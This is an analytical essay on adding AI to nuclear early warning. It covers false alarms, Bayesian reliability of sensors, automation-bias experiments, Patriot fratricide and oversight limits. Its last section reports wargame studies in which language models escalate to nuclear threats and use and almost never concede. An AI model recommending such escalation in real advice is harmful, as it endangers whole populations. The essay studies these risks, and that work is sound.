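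In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared both theories with the history of US nuclear forces and mostly agreed with Perrow. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he thought the 1979 and 1980 alarms could have gone worse if Soviet missile tests had happened at the same moment or if relations had been tenser. He also thought officials blamed a cheap chip or a careless individual because they were reluctant to admit that the organisation had designed parts of the system badly.

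These alarms provide some good evidence for the high-reliability side. People stopped every one of them and learned from them. NORAD launched fighters during the November 1979 alarm but not in June 1980. SAC then told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. After the 1979 alarm, the Air Force built a separate $16 million site so that nobody would have to test software on the live system.

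But the 1980 alarm closely resembles the accidents in Perrow's book. The filler messages were a safety measure, but they caused the false attack warning because they shared a format with the real one. NORAD's staff couldn't see the error because they had no display of what they were sending out. The attempt to diagnose it caused another alert. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) says that the system consisted of 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions. Probably no one could have predicted all the ways they might interact. Four years later, GAO found that false events were still occurring.

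The two sides are partly answering different questions. The record supports high-reliability theory's claim that trained people can catch false alarms, and Perrow's claim that engineers can't stop them from occurring. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, accepted both points when he told Carter to expect another false alert from some unrelated malfunction and to rely on the people reading the data. That was reasonable advice when those people had a second source of data to read. Whether they would still have one with AI depends on how it is installed, and this greatly affects the odds that they catch a false alarm.

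### How much should anyone believe an alarm?

Suppose that an alarm detects 99% of attacks and sounds falsely on 1 day in 10,000. These numbers are illustrative, since the real ones are secret or unknown. Even with an alarm this accurate, a warning would not mean that an attack is almost certainly under way, because attacks are much rarer than false alarms.

Let *p* be the chance of an attack on a given day before anyone hears the alarm. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm is real is

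0.99*p* ÷ (0.99*p* + 0.0001(1 − *p*)).

If *p* is 1 in 1,000,000, the answer is about 1%. With the same equipment, the answer rises to about 91% if *p* is 1 in 1,000, as it might be in a severe crisis.

Suppose that two sensors with these figures must both sound before anyone treats the warning as real. If their errors are independent, the chance that both sound falsely on the same day is 0.0001 × 0.0001, or once in 100 million days. A double alarm then means about a 99% chance of attack, even when *p* is 1 in 1,000,000. This is why dual phenomenology is so effective. It slightly raises the chance of missing an attack, because both sensors will detect the same attack only about 98% of the time.

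Finally, suppose that both sensors use the same AI model, and that 10% of each sensor's false alarms come from a model flaw that sets off both at once. A false double alarm now happens about once in 100,000 days, a thousand times as often as before. The table shows the expected counts over 100 million days.

| Rule for an alarm | Chance of attack each day | Alarms for real attacks | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
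|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99 | 10,000 | About 1% |
| One sensor | 1 in 1,000 | 99,000 | 9,990 | About 91% |
| Two independent sensors | 1 in 1,000,000 | 98 | 1 | About 99% |
| Two sensors sharing 10% of false alarms | 1 in 1,000,000 | 98 | 1,001 | About 9% |

A shared flaw of this kind is a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several supposedly independent safeguards fail together. An officer told that two sensors agree could not tell whether the figure was 99% or 9%. The sensors would still detect physically different signals, heat and radio waves, but that difference protects only the sensors, and the flaw would be in the software that interprets their data.

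AI could make satellite and radar warnings less independent of each other. A contractor might build the software for both from the same underlying model, or train both on the same simulated attacks. A single model might also read both data streams. After detecting a suspicious heat signal, it might be more likely to classify radar clutter as a missile, and then report the two as separate confirmations.

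Shared errors can easily cancel out an improvement in accuracy. Suppose AI cut each sensor's false alarms tenfold, from 1 day in 10,000 to 1 day in 100,000. If the two old sensors were perfectly independent, simultaneous false alarms would still become more frequent if more than about 1 in 1,000 of the new false alarms hit both sensors. But today's sensors probably aren't perfectly independent. If they already shared 1% of their false alarms, the new sensors could share up to about 10% before simultaneous false alarms became more frequent. AI could therefore make warning safer even with some shared errors, but checking this would require measuring how many errors the sensors share under the old and new systems, because accuracy figures for each sensor alone don't show it.

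### Predicting an attack before it starts

The calculation depends heavily on *p*, the probability of an attack as estimated before the alarm sounds. A warning officer has to guess it from the political situation. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union tried to compute something similar with VRYAN (an abbreviation of the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack"), a program that scored the likelihood of a US first strike. VRYAN was a forerunner of predictive warning, which tries to infer from indirect signs, before any missiles are launched, that an attack is coming.

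Nobody can check whether the scores from a program of this kind are accurate, because no nuclear-armed state has ever suffered a nuclear first strike and there is no record of which signs come before one. The data may also be biased, since an intelligence officer whose superiors have asked for signs of war preparations will probably find some. And if a high score leads a state to put its forces on alert, its rival may respond with precautions of its own, which the program would then count as further signs of attack.

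The individual signs are also ambiguous. In November 1983, during the NATO exercise Able Archer, American intelligence officers noticed that Soviet aircraft in Eastern Europe had stopped flying. Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* quotes Leonard Perroots, an Air Force intelligence chief at the time, as writing that the lack of flying "could always be explained." About a week after the flights stopped, photographs showed fully armed Soviet fighters on alert in East Germany. The same facts could have reflected a training schedule, fear of an American attack, or preparation for a Soviet one.

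A secret 1990 review for the US President concluded that America might have unintentionally put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" in 1983, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). The review supports the view that Soviet fear was real, but it doesn't establish how much of that fear came from VRYAN's scores, which may have reflected what Soviet leaders already believed.

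Modern software could search for such signs in far more data. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Agahi describes this as a way to identify threats, not to score a rival's intentions. But a system that lists suspicious connections would need little change to produce such a score.

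The predictive model's estimate of *p* would matter most when a sensor also gave an alarm. In the illustrative example, a model that wrongly raised *p* from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 would raise the probability that the alarm was real from 1% to 91%, even though the sensor data had not changed. Worse, if the model and the sensor software drew on the same data, a single misleading signal could both raise *p* and trigger the alarm, and the officer would count it twice.

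People don't seem to apply the prior consistently either. Chatham House compared the 1983 and 1995 alarms partly to study whether international tension affects how people judge a warning. Petrov dismissed his alarm at one of the worst moments of the Cold War, while the 1995 alarm reached Yeltsin's briefcase when relations were good. Two cases can't settle the question, especially since one involved a duty officer and the other a president, but they are a reason not to assume that leaders will discount an alarm in calm times.

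### What would the software learn from?

There are no data from nuclear missile attacks on which to train a warning system, but there are data from missile launches. Hart and Goldwater explain that the satellites of 1980 compared heat signals with those previously observed from Soviet missiles, and states have gone on testing missiles ever since. There are also plenty of examples of harmless events. Forden and colleagues wrote in 2000 that Russia had more than 15 years' experience of filtering out rare reflections, and an "enviable database" of natural phenomena. A machine-learning system could probably learn a lot from these records about how to tell a rocket plume from a cloud.

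The records can't contain a large nuclear attack, and deciding whether a launch is part of one is a different problem from detecting the launch. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands for troop training, and the early trajectory of one of them was consistent with an impact in the United States. The sensors had correctly detected real missiles. If anyone had mistaken the launches for an attack, a better plume detector would not have corrected the error.

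Engineers therefore have to simulate attacks, and Klare and Liang warn that a model may learn the quirks of the simulation. They must guess how many missiles the enemy would fire, from where, in what order, and what the sensors would register as the attack destroyed some of them. The simulation might, for example, always begin with submarine-launched missiles because the planners think a sensible enemy would fire those first. The model could then give too little weight to an attack that begins differently.

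Harmless events can be unfamiliar too. The Soviet Union had brought its satellites into its command system only in 1983, the year of Petrov's alarm. If the warning system had used machine learning, its training data might have included few or no reflections from high clouds near an equinox. Specialists call it distribution shift when a system's operating conditions differ from those in its training data. Its accuracy in tests is then no longer a guide to how well it will perform. A crisis is likely to bring such conditions, with more aircraft flying, more exercises, damaged equipment and perhaps weapons that nobody has seen in use.

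In such a case it would help if the software indicated that it was unsure, but machine-learning systems can give high confidence scores to inputs unlike anything in their training data. A system's scores are calibrated if, for example, about 99% of the signals it scores at 99% are missiles. Engineers can check this on familiar data, but that doesn't guarantee the scores will be calibrated on unfamiliar data.

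Even a calibrated score can mislead. Suppose half the training examples were attacks, because a model would learn little about attacks if they made up only one in a million examples. A score of 99% then means that an attack is 99 times as likely as a harmless event to produce the signal. If the chance of an attack that day, *p*, is 1 in 1,000,000, the probability of an attack given the signal is only about 1 in 10,000. Correcting for this takes simple arithmetic, but it requires an estimate of *p*, and a display that shows only "99%" makes the correction easy to skip.

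When an AI warning system makes an error, it may be difficult to find out why. After the 1980 incidents, engineers checked over 400 circuits and 3,000 wires and concluded that one chip had caused the alarms. In a neural network, an error may come from millions of numerical settings acting together, leaving no single part to replace. Retraining might remove the error but also change how the model treats other signals. Failures in conventional software can be hard to explain too, and NORAD never managed to reproduce the one in 1979. But its engineers could at least write a rule to block a repeat and test that the rule worked.

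Retraining also means more testing, and test data has entered live warning systems more than once. Besides the 1979 alarm, a declassified military message held by the National Security Archive describes a test in which an operator at a station in Australia set a switch wrongly, and the station transmitted test data as real. The test team recognised the mistake. The writer then gave an assurance that the established test procedures ruled out any false alert.

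The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a summary of a workshop with 30 specialists, concludes that AI is riskiest where the stakes are high, real data are scarce and human oversight is difficult. Judging whether an attack is under way meets all three conditions. However, participants classed existing early-warning software as a low-stakes use because it consists of rule-based programs that combine data. They were more worried about generative AI, which produces new text or images.

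### When would AI help?

There is a serious case for using AI in early warning because sensors produce so many ambiguous signals. In the 18 months to June 1980, according to Hart and Goldwater, US command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings or adjustments, nearly seven a day. They held another 147 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. Software that separated missiles from other things more accurately would ease the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks.

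Agahi reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reject false missile tracks. AI might also compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or recognize readings that suggest a sensor is broken. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) notes that scholars disagree about whether such tools would give leaders more time or speed up escalation until people can't control it.

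AI could also help prevent missed attacks. Hart and Goldwater worried that the officers of 1980, who were good at recognising bad data, might not have recognised a real attack that arrived in the middle of it. Software that could isolate a faulty feed while still tracking genuine signals would help in that situation.

The historical false alarms make a weaker case for AI. In 1979 and 1980, better classification of heat signals would not have helped, because the errors did not come from the sensors. NORAD fixed those problems with a separate test site, a new message format, and ordinary software that checked whether outgoing messages matched the incoming data. After the 1983 alarm, the Soviet Union apparently stationed a satellite where it could view the American missile fields from a second angle, so that sunlight could not blind both views at once. The 1995 alarm could have been avoided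 by passing on the letter that notified Russia of the rocket launch. An AI system might have flagged some of these errors, but each had a cheaper remedy. The Federation of American Scientists recommends comparing AI with such alternatives before adopting it, and its workshop found that the United States had no known agreed metrics for doing so.

To reduce false alarms overall, AI would have to do the particular job better than simpler remedies, which is most plausible for sorting everyday signals and least plausible for judging whether an attack has begun. Its accuracy would also have to hold up in a crisis, though nobody can run enough realistic trials to be sure of that. The satellite and radar software would need separate models and training data, and preferably separate teams. Officers would also need to keep a direct view of sensor data that no AI had processed. In 1980, a feed that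 bypassed the faulty equipment exposed the error. Pathfinder, NORAD's system for merging sensor data, gives operators one common picture, which is convenient but would remove this check if it became their only picture.

Separate systems can disagree, which can confuse people who have only minutes to decide. In 1985 GAO listed it as a defect that NORAD's computers and those of other commands did not process data identically. But if two displays can never disagree, one can't reveal an error in the other. A state that wants two independent warnings has to accept that they will sometimes conflict, and decide in advance what its officers should do when that happens.

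## Does a human in the loop catch the machine's mistakes?

When two warnings conflict, or agree but are both wrong, the last safeguard is a person who notices the problem. A state can keep a human in the loop, who must approve each action, or on the loop, where the system acts unless the human stops it. Neither arrangement guarantees that the person will spot an error. Several nuclear-armed states have promised human control of nuclear decisions, but Saltini and Pan (2024) argue in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that such promises provide "little more than an illusion of safety" unless states can also show that an accidental launch is sufficiently unlikely.

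People can trust a machine too much or too little, and either error could contribute to a mistaken launch. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, might lead an officer to pass on a false alarm. An officer might also overrule software that had correctly classified a rocket as harmless because of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output when it is better than one's own judgement.

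### What a useful check requires

A person needs some information that did not come from the machine to catch its mistakes. American officers had such information in June 1980, because some sensor data reached them without passing through NORAD's faulty equipment. A President probably would not have it, because a warning reaches the President as a summary of what other people have read from their displays. Warning conferences bring in more people, but the extra people add no evidence if everyone is looking at the same merged picture.

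The person also needs time to compare the machine's output with other evidence, and a launch on warning leaves only minutes. But even years may not be enough if people assume the machine is right. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran its branches. There was plenty of evidence against the software, but officials found it easier to believe that hundreds of people were stealing.

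People can lose the skill to judge a machine's output when the machine does the work. The CSET study describes how an Air France jet's autopilot shut off over the Atlantic in 2009 after ice disrupted the plane's speed readings. The crew then stalled the plane, a situation that automation had made rare for pilots. The computer warned them of the stall, but among so many other alerts that they had trouble working out what was happening. A warning officer whose software handles every routine signal would similarly get little practice at judging signals without it.

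Finally, the person needs the authority to refuse. In the American system, the President can refuse to launch but is far from the sensor data. Warning officers are close to the data and can report their doubts, as Petrov did in the Soviet Union in 1983, but they cannot stop a President who believes the alarm. Missile crews can check that an order is authentic, but not that the warning behind it is true. Even officers who can dismiss an alarm may hesitate. If they dismiss a real attack, their country could lose its missiles, whereas passing on a false alarm leaves the decision to someone else.

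### What the experiments found

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. The journal version came out in 2024, but the survey took place in 2022, so most respondents had little experience of chatbots.

Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's by checking its shape against a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at an aircraft with some features hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer, while in the control rounds they got no advice. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished extensive testing and training or was still undergoing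 it, and whether its advice was correct.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. How often they switched after advice from an AI depended on their background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that complete novices distrust AI, people who know a little overestimate it, and people who know a lot can tell when to doubt it. Less confident participants also switched more. Those who failed every practice round switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. People switched after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds.

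These differences are modest. About half of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. The switching rates therefore measure how readily people follow AI advice, not how often it misleads them.

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets' mistakes with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer.

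| Measure | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds in which the AI was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Wrong advice from the AI misled the cadets about 1 time in 12, compared with more than 1 time in 6 for the public.

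The researchers also concluded that both groups showed much more algorithm aversion than automation bias, but this finding is doubtful. The AI was right in about half of the rounds, so the figures in the table imply that both groups rejected roughly 90% of its correct advice. The most likely explanation for such a high figure is that the count includes people whose first answer already matched the advice, so they had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

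It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues think training probably helped, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI and did better in the practice rounds, but once the analysis controlled for group, neither AI knowledge nor practice performance predicted who would follow wrong advice. The cadets' advantage might instead come from selective admissions, or from taking the exercise more seriously. The two surveys were also three years apart, and AI became much more familiar in that time.

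Neither experiment shows how a leader with minutes to decide would behave. The participants could check the AI's advice against a picture, but a President has no comparable way to check a radar track. The participants also worked alone with nothing at stake, while a President would be talking to frightened advisers. Both experiments measured only errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and not errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm.

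The AI in the experiments was also wrong about half the time, far more often than any system a military would put into service. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies, which suggests that the experiments understate the problem. But Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people grew more wary of algorithms as the stakes rose. It is therefore hard to say whether a President would be more likely to trust an AI too much or too little. The cadets are a better guide to future warning officers, who will do similar work after similar training.

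### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot air-defence units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had classified both planes as enemy missiles, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). The Patriot needs a person's approval to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it.

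*Patriot Wars*, by Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, describes how the Army came to rely on the automatic mode. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot worked in lower, more crowded air, where it was much more likely to misidentify what it tracked. When the Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, it advised crews in its guidance not to use the automatic mode. But crews used that mode against Iraqi missiles in 1991, and the Army became very confident in it. Hawley warned against relying on it in 1992, without success. By 2002, it was the default in official guidance, according to the CSET study.

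The F/A-18 was lost even though commanders had just added a human check. After the Tornado was hit, they wanted a "second look" before any further launch, so they kept the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Electromagnetic interference then caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The officer either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

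An Army board later recommended a reprimand because the officer had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The CSET study reports criticism that this training emphasised "rote drills" over judgement. It also says that in some of the 2003 incidents the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a person approved firing at a misidentified target. Requiring approval did not prevent these mistakes, because the crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system.

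The crews also had too little information to question the machine's alarms. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* points out that automatic firing would have made more sense under heavy missile attack. But the US and its allies soon controlled the air, so an object in the sky was much more likely to be friendly. An alarm is less believable when real attacks are rare, as they were here and are in nuclear warning.

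SpaceNews reports that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called the Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a "substantial success" even though the system had shot down friendly aircraft. But Hawley counts 2 friendly aircraft among 11 engagements, and an error rate anywhere near that would be unacceptable in a nuclear warning system.

The CSET study found that Aegis, a similar system used by the US Navy, relies more on people. Aegis crews can switch on automatic functions one at a time, while Hawley describes the Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing. Several qualified sailors help identify each radar contact, and they can do this by hand even in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty, and told crews to get as many aircraft as possible to investigate a contact that did not respond.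 But if time was short, the manual told them to assume that the contact was an enemy.

The Navy's approach has failed too. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, a warship with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to the CSET study, Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military one. The West Point study describes this as algorithm aversion. The CSET study says only that the crew did not seem to recognise the information, so they may have misread the display rather than distrusted it. There have been too few accidents to tell which service's approach is safer, but this one shows that people can make a fatal mistake even when the machine's information is correct.

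### Fewer false alarms, but more uncaught ones

An AI system could reduce false alarms and still make a mistaken launch more likely. Suppose that a warning system produces 1,000 false alarms and the people reviewing them catch 99%, leaving 10 uncaught. If AI halves the false alarms to 500, but reviewers trust the new system more and catch only 95%, 25 go uncaught. These numbers are illustrative, and other safeguards might still prevent an uncaught alarm from leading to a launch.

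The number of uncaught false alarms is *F*(1 − *c*), where *F* is the number of false alarms and *c* is the share that reviewers catch. When *c* is close to 1, a small fall in it has a large effect. If *c* falls from 99% to 95%, the share of false alarms that reviewers miss rises fivefold, from 1% to 5%. AI would then have to cut false alarms by 80% to keep the number of uncaught ones from rising.

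The share of false alarms that reviewers catch could fall even if they remained just as careful. AI would probably be best at removing the obvious ones, such as a signal from a broken sensor, which people already catch. If reviewers were catching 990 of 1,000 false alarms and AI removed 500 of those 990, the 10 that fool people would remain. Reviewers would then catch 490 of 500, or 98% instead of 99%, and the AI would have saved them work without making anyone safer.

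| Situation | False alarms | Share caught | Uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 99% | 10 |
| AI removes only alarms that people already caught | 500 | 98% | 10 |
| AI halves false alarms, but people trust it too much | 500 | 95% | 25 |
| AI cuts false alarms by 80%, but people trust it too much | 200 | 95% | 10 |
| AI halves false alarms and people catch as large a share as before | 500 | 99% | 5 |

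The last row shows that AI can help if reviewers stay as good as they were. But it would be hard to tell from their record in actual operation whether they had. Reviewers who catch only 95% of serious false alarms would still catch 20 in a row 36% of the time, while those who catch 99% would do so 82% of the time. Drills could provide more data, though people who suspect that an alarm is a drill may react differently than they would to a real one.

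### When the AI is far upstream

In these examples, the reviewer at least knows that a machine produced the alarm. In his Arms Control Association article, Shanahan worries about cases in which leaders do not know this. He argues that a nuclear decision comes at the end of a long process that draws on many systems outside nuclear command. These include intelligence sensors, conventional weapons networks, and software such as Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for analysing images with AI. Each can shape what leaders believe about a crisis. A person could then make the final decision, as every official promise requires, based on information that AI had distorted much earlier.

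Suppose an image-recognition model wrongly labels a line of fuel trucks as mobile missile launchers. A language model summarises that day's reports and writes that the rival is dispersing its launchers. An analyst includes the sentence in an assessment, and a planner uses the assessment to draft options. The President then hears from both the intelligence staff and the military planners that the rival is preparing to fire. Both warnings rest on the same mislabelled image, though they sound like two separate sources. Several people handled the information, but none of them had a reason to go back to the image.

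Shanahan recommends that officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and that governments map how AI in conventional systems could affect nuclear decisions. He warns that in a crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence. Disclosure would therefore mainly help analysts and planners, who have more time to check a claim. A President who learned only that a report involved AI would find it hard to know how much to discount it.

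Shanahan offers no case in which this has happened in nuclear command. But no step in his argument requires anything unusual, and the matching screens in the 1979 false alarm show how a shared source can mislead. Shaw and colleagues similarly warn that keeping a human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient if technology makes the information unreliable.

Time pressure makes the upstream problem worse, but more time would not necessarily solve it. A leader with a week to decide could still be misled if every report relied on the same bad data. Someone would have to trace the claim back to the original image, which they would do only if they had reason to doubt the claim.

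### Do training and better design solve the problem?

One reply is that people also make mistakes, so it is unfair to judge AI against a perfect human. Shanahan himself says that humans "are and will forever remain highly fallible". A person might still do better with AI than without it, so the right comparison is between the whole warning system, including its people, before and after AI is added. This is a good reply to anyone who would reject AI because its users are sometimes biased, but it doesn't show that adding AI would make any particular system safer.

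A stronger reply is that automation bias can be reduced. The West Point results fit this view, although they do not prove that training was the cause. The CSET study recommends requiring users to show that they understand a system, keeping its design consistent through upgrades, and regularly revising the rules for its use. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found the best designs get people to verify the output themselves. Explanations of the output can increase misplaced trust if they are simplistic or hard to follow.

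In the experiments, participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, which may have made them less likely to defer to it. A warning centre could have one officer record a judgement from the sensor data before seeing the AI's classification. This would preserve some independence from the AI and give officers practice at judging signals unaided, but it would take up some of the few minutes available.

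Experience does not always help. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes research in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI's recommendation, but also cites a study in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones. Training operators not to follow wrong recommendations might not reduce errors of omission, and both kinds of error matter in a warning centre.

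Many important decisions also come before any operator is involved. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that military software often causes accidents because its users can comment only near the end of development, when changing the design is too expensive. He cites a study of military aviation accidents which found that 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions came at the concept stage. Hawley told him that an early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group ARI, says that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is in service.

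Even a skilled operator cannot detect some faults. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. Its software lost precision when the system ran for a long time without a restart. According to *Machine Failing*, specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the system for so long. The crew could not have found the timing error by being more vigilant, and needed someone to tell them about it or install the correction.

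Training and design therefore help most with warning officers. Governments can select them, drill them, test them with planted errors, and give them sensor data that no AI has processed. With enough effort, officers might keep catching 99% of false alarms after governments introduce AI.

There is much less reason to expect a President to catch the AI's mistakes. Voters do not choose Presidents for their skill at judging warning data, and a President's other duties compete with training for time. The President would also hear about the AI's output second-hand, from the same people who had failed to catch the error. The President's approval is still valuable because a leader can refuse to launch for reasons unrelated to the data, such as doubting that a rival would attack without any political cause. But this is a judgement about the rival, so it does not count as a check on the software.

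## What do language models advise in simulated nuclear crises?

A language model could do some of the staff work that a leader relies on to judge whether a rival would attack. Suppose two nuclear-armed states are fighting over an island. A model might condense the night's 400 intelligence reports into one page and omit the only report that mentions a secret peace offer. It might draft five possible responses to a missile strike, including a nuclear threat. Planners might have it play the rival's leader in an exercise to see how he could react to each response.

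In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, argues that the Pentagon should build models that estimate an enemy's reactions. In his invented example, planners ask how China would respond if the United States destroyed a naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons. The model gives a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat these figures as one input among several.

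Researchers have mostly put a model in a leader's place, or asked it to pick an action from a list, and counted how often it picked a nuclear one. This is simpler than testing what the model would advise.

### The simulations of 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and co-authors had models act as the leaders of invented nations. The models included Meta's Llama-2 Chat and early versions of ChatGPT and Claude, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the models escalated, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. The escalation was sudden and unpredictable. Discover Magazine reports that it happened even in seemingly neutral situations.

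*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and co-authors, compared language models with human national security experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. The wargame had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether models are more likely than experts to use nuclear weapons. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues say only that they can be. Both report that the models' answers shifted when the scenario changed. In another 2024 study, Shrivastava and co-authors found that rewording a military crisis, or running the same prompt again, changed the models' decisions.

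AI companies have since replaced all of these models several times. The 2024 work now matters mostly because it raised two problems, escalation and inconsistency, that researchers have tested for in newer models.

### Twenty-one games between models

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides moved at the same time. Each assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

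The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne scored each action from −95 to 1,000, without showing the models the scores, and measured escalation mainly by the highest score a side reached. Limited nuclear use against a military target scored 450, a nuclear threat against major cities 850, and all-out nuclear war 1,000. Each model played a side 14 times, and the table gives the share of those times it reached each of these levels.

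| Model | 450 or higher | 850 or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached 450 in 95% of the games, and headlines reported this figure as the rate of nuclear use. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same figure for threats. Both versions have a basis in the paper, because both sides also made nuclear signals, such as putting weapons on alert, in 95% of the games.

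The figure for nuclear use is probably somewhat too high. The actions that scored 850 and 950 were threats, so a side that threatened cities without firing anything would still count as having passed 450. Payne mentions three occasions on which a state made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. The game also simulated accidents by giving each nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of being replaced with one up to three steps higher, and the table counts the replacements. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way. It had chosen a final warning in one and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, although some of the paper's footnotes wrongly say it chose all-out war. Gemini chose all-out war once.

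Even with these corrections, the models rarely backed down. Eight of the 30 actions involved some concession, including proposing a ceasefire, and no model chose any of them in the tournament. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

Deadlines appeared to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to escalate. It reached 450 on 17% of the sides it played without a deadline and on all of the sides it played with one. Payne hypothesizes that OpenAI trained the model to prefer restraint, by rewarding answers that human raters liked, and that approaching defeat can override this preference. But, as Payne acknowledges, the games with deadlines also had different scenarios. In one, the model read that the enemy might launch within hours, that hesitation meant annihilation, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". GPT-5.2 might have responded to those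 instructions more than to the deadline.

### The same questions, asked five times

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested models on single questions instead of long games. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five actions: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers varied which real country was receiving the advice, and raised the pressure in some versions by adding sentences. This produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

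The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. Each recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers to the escalation questions, and Claude never did. They recommended threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven.

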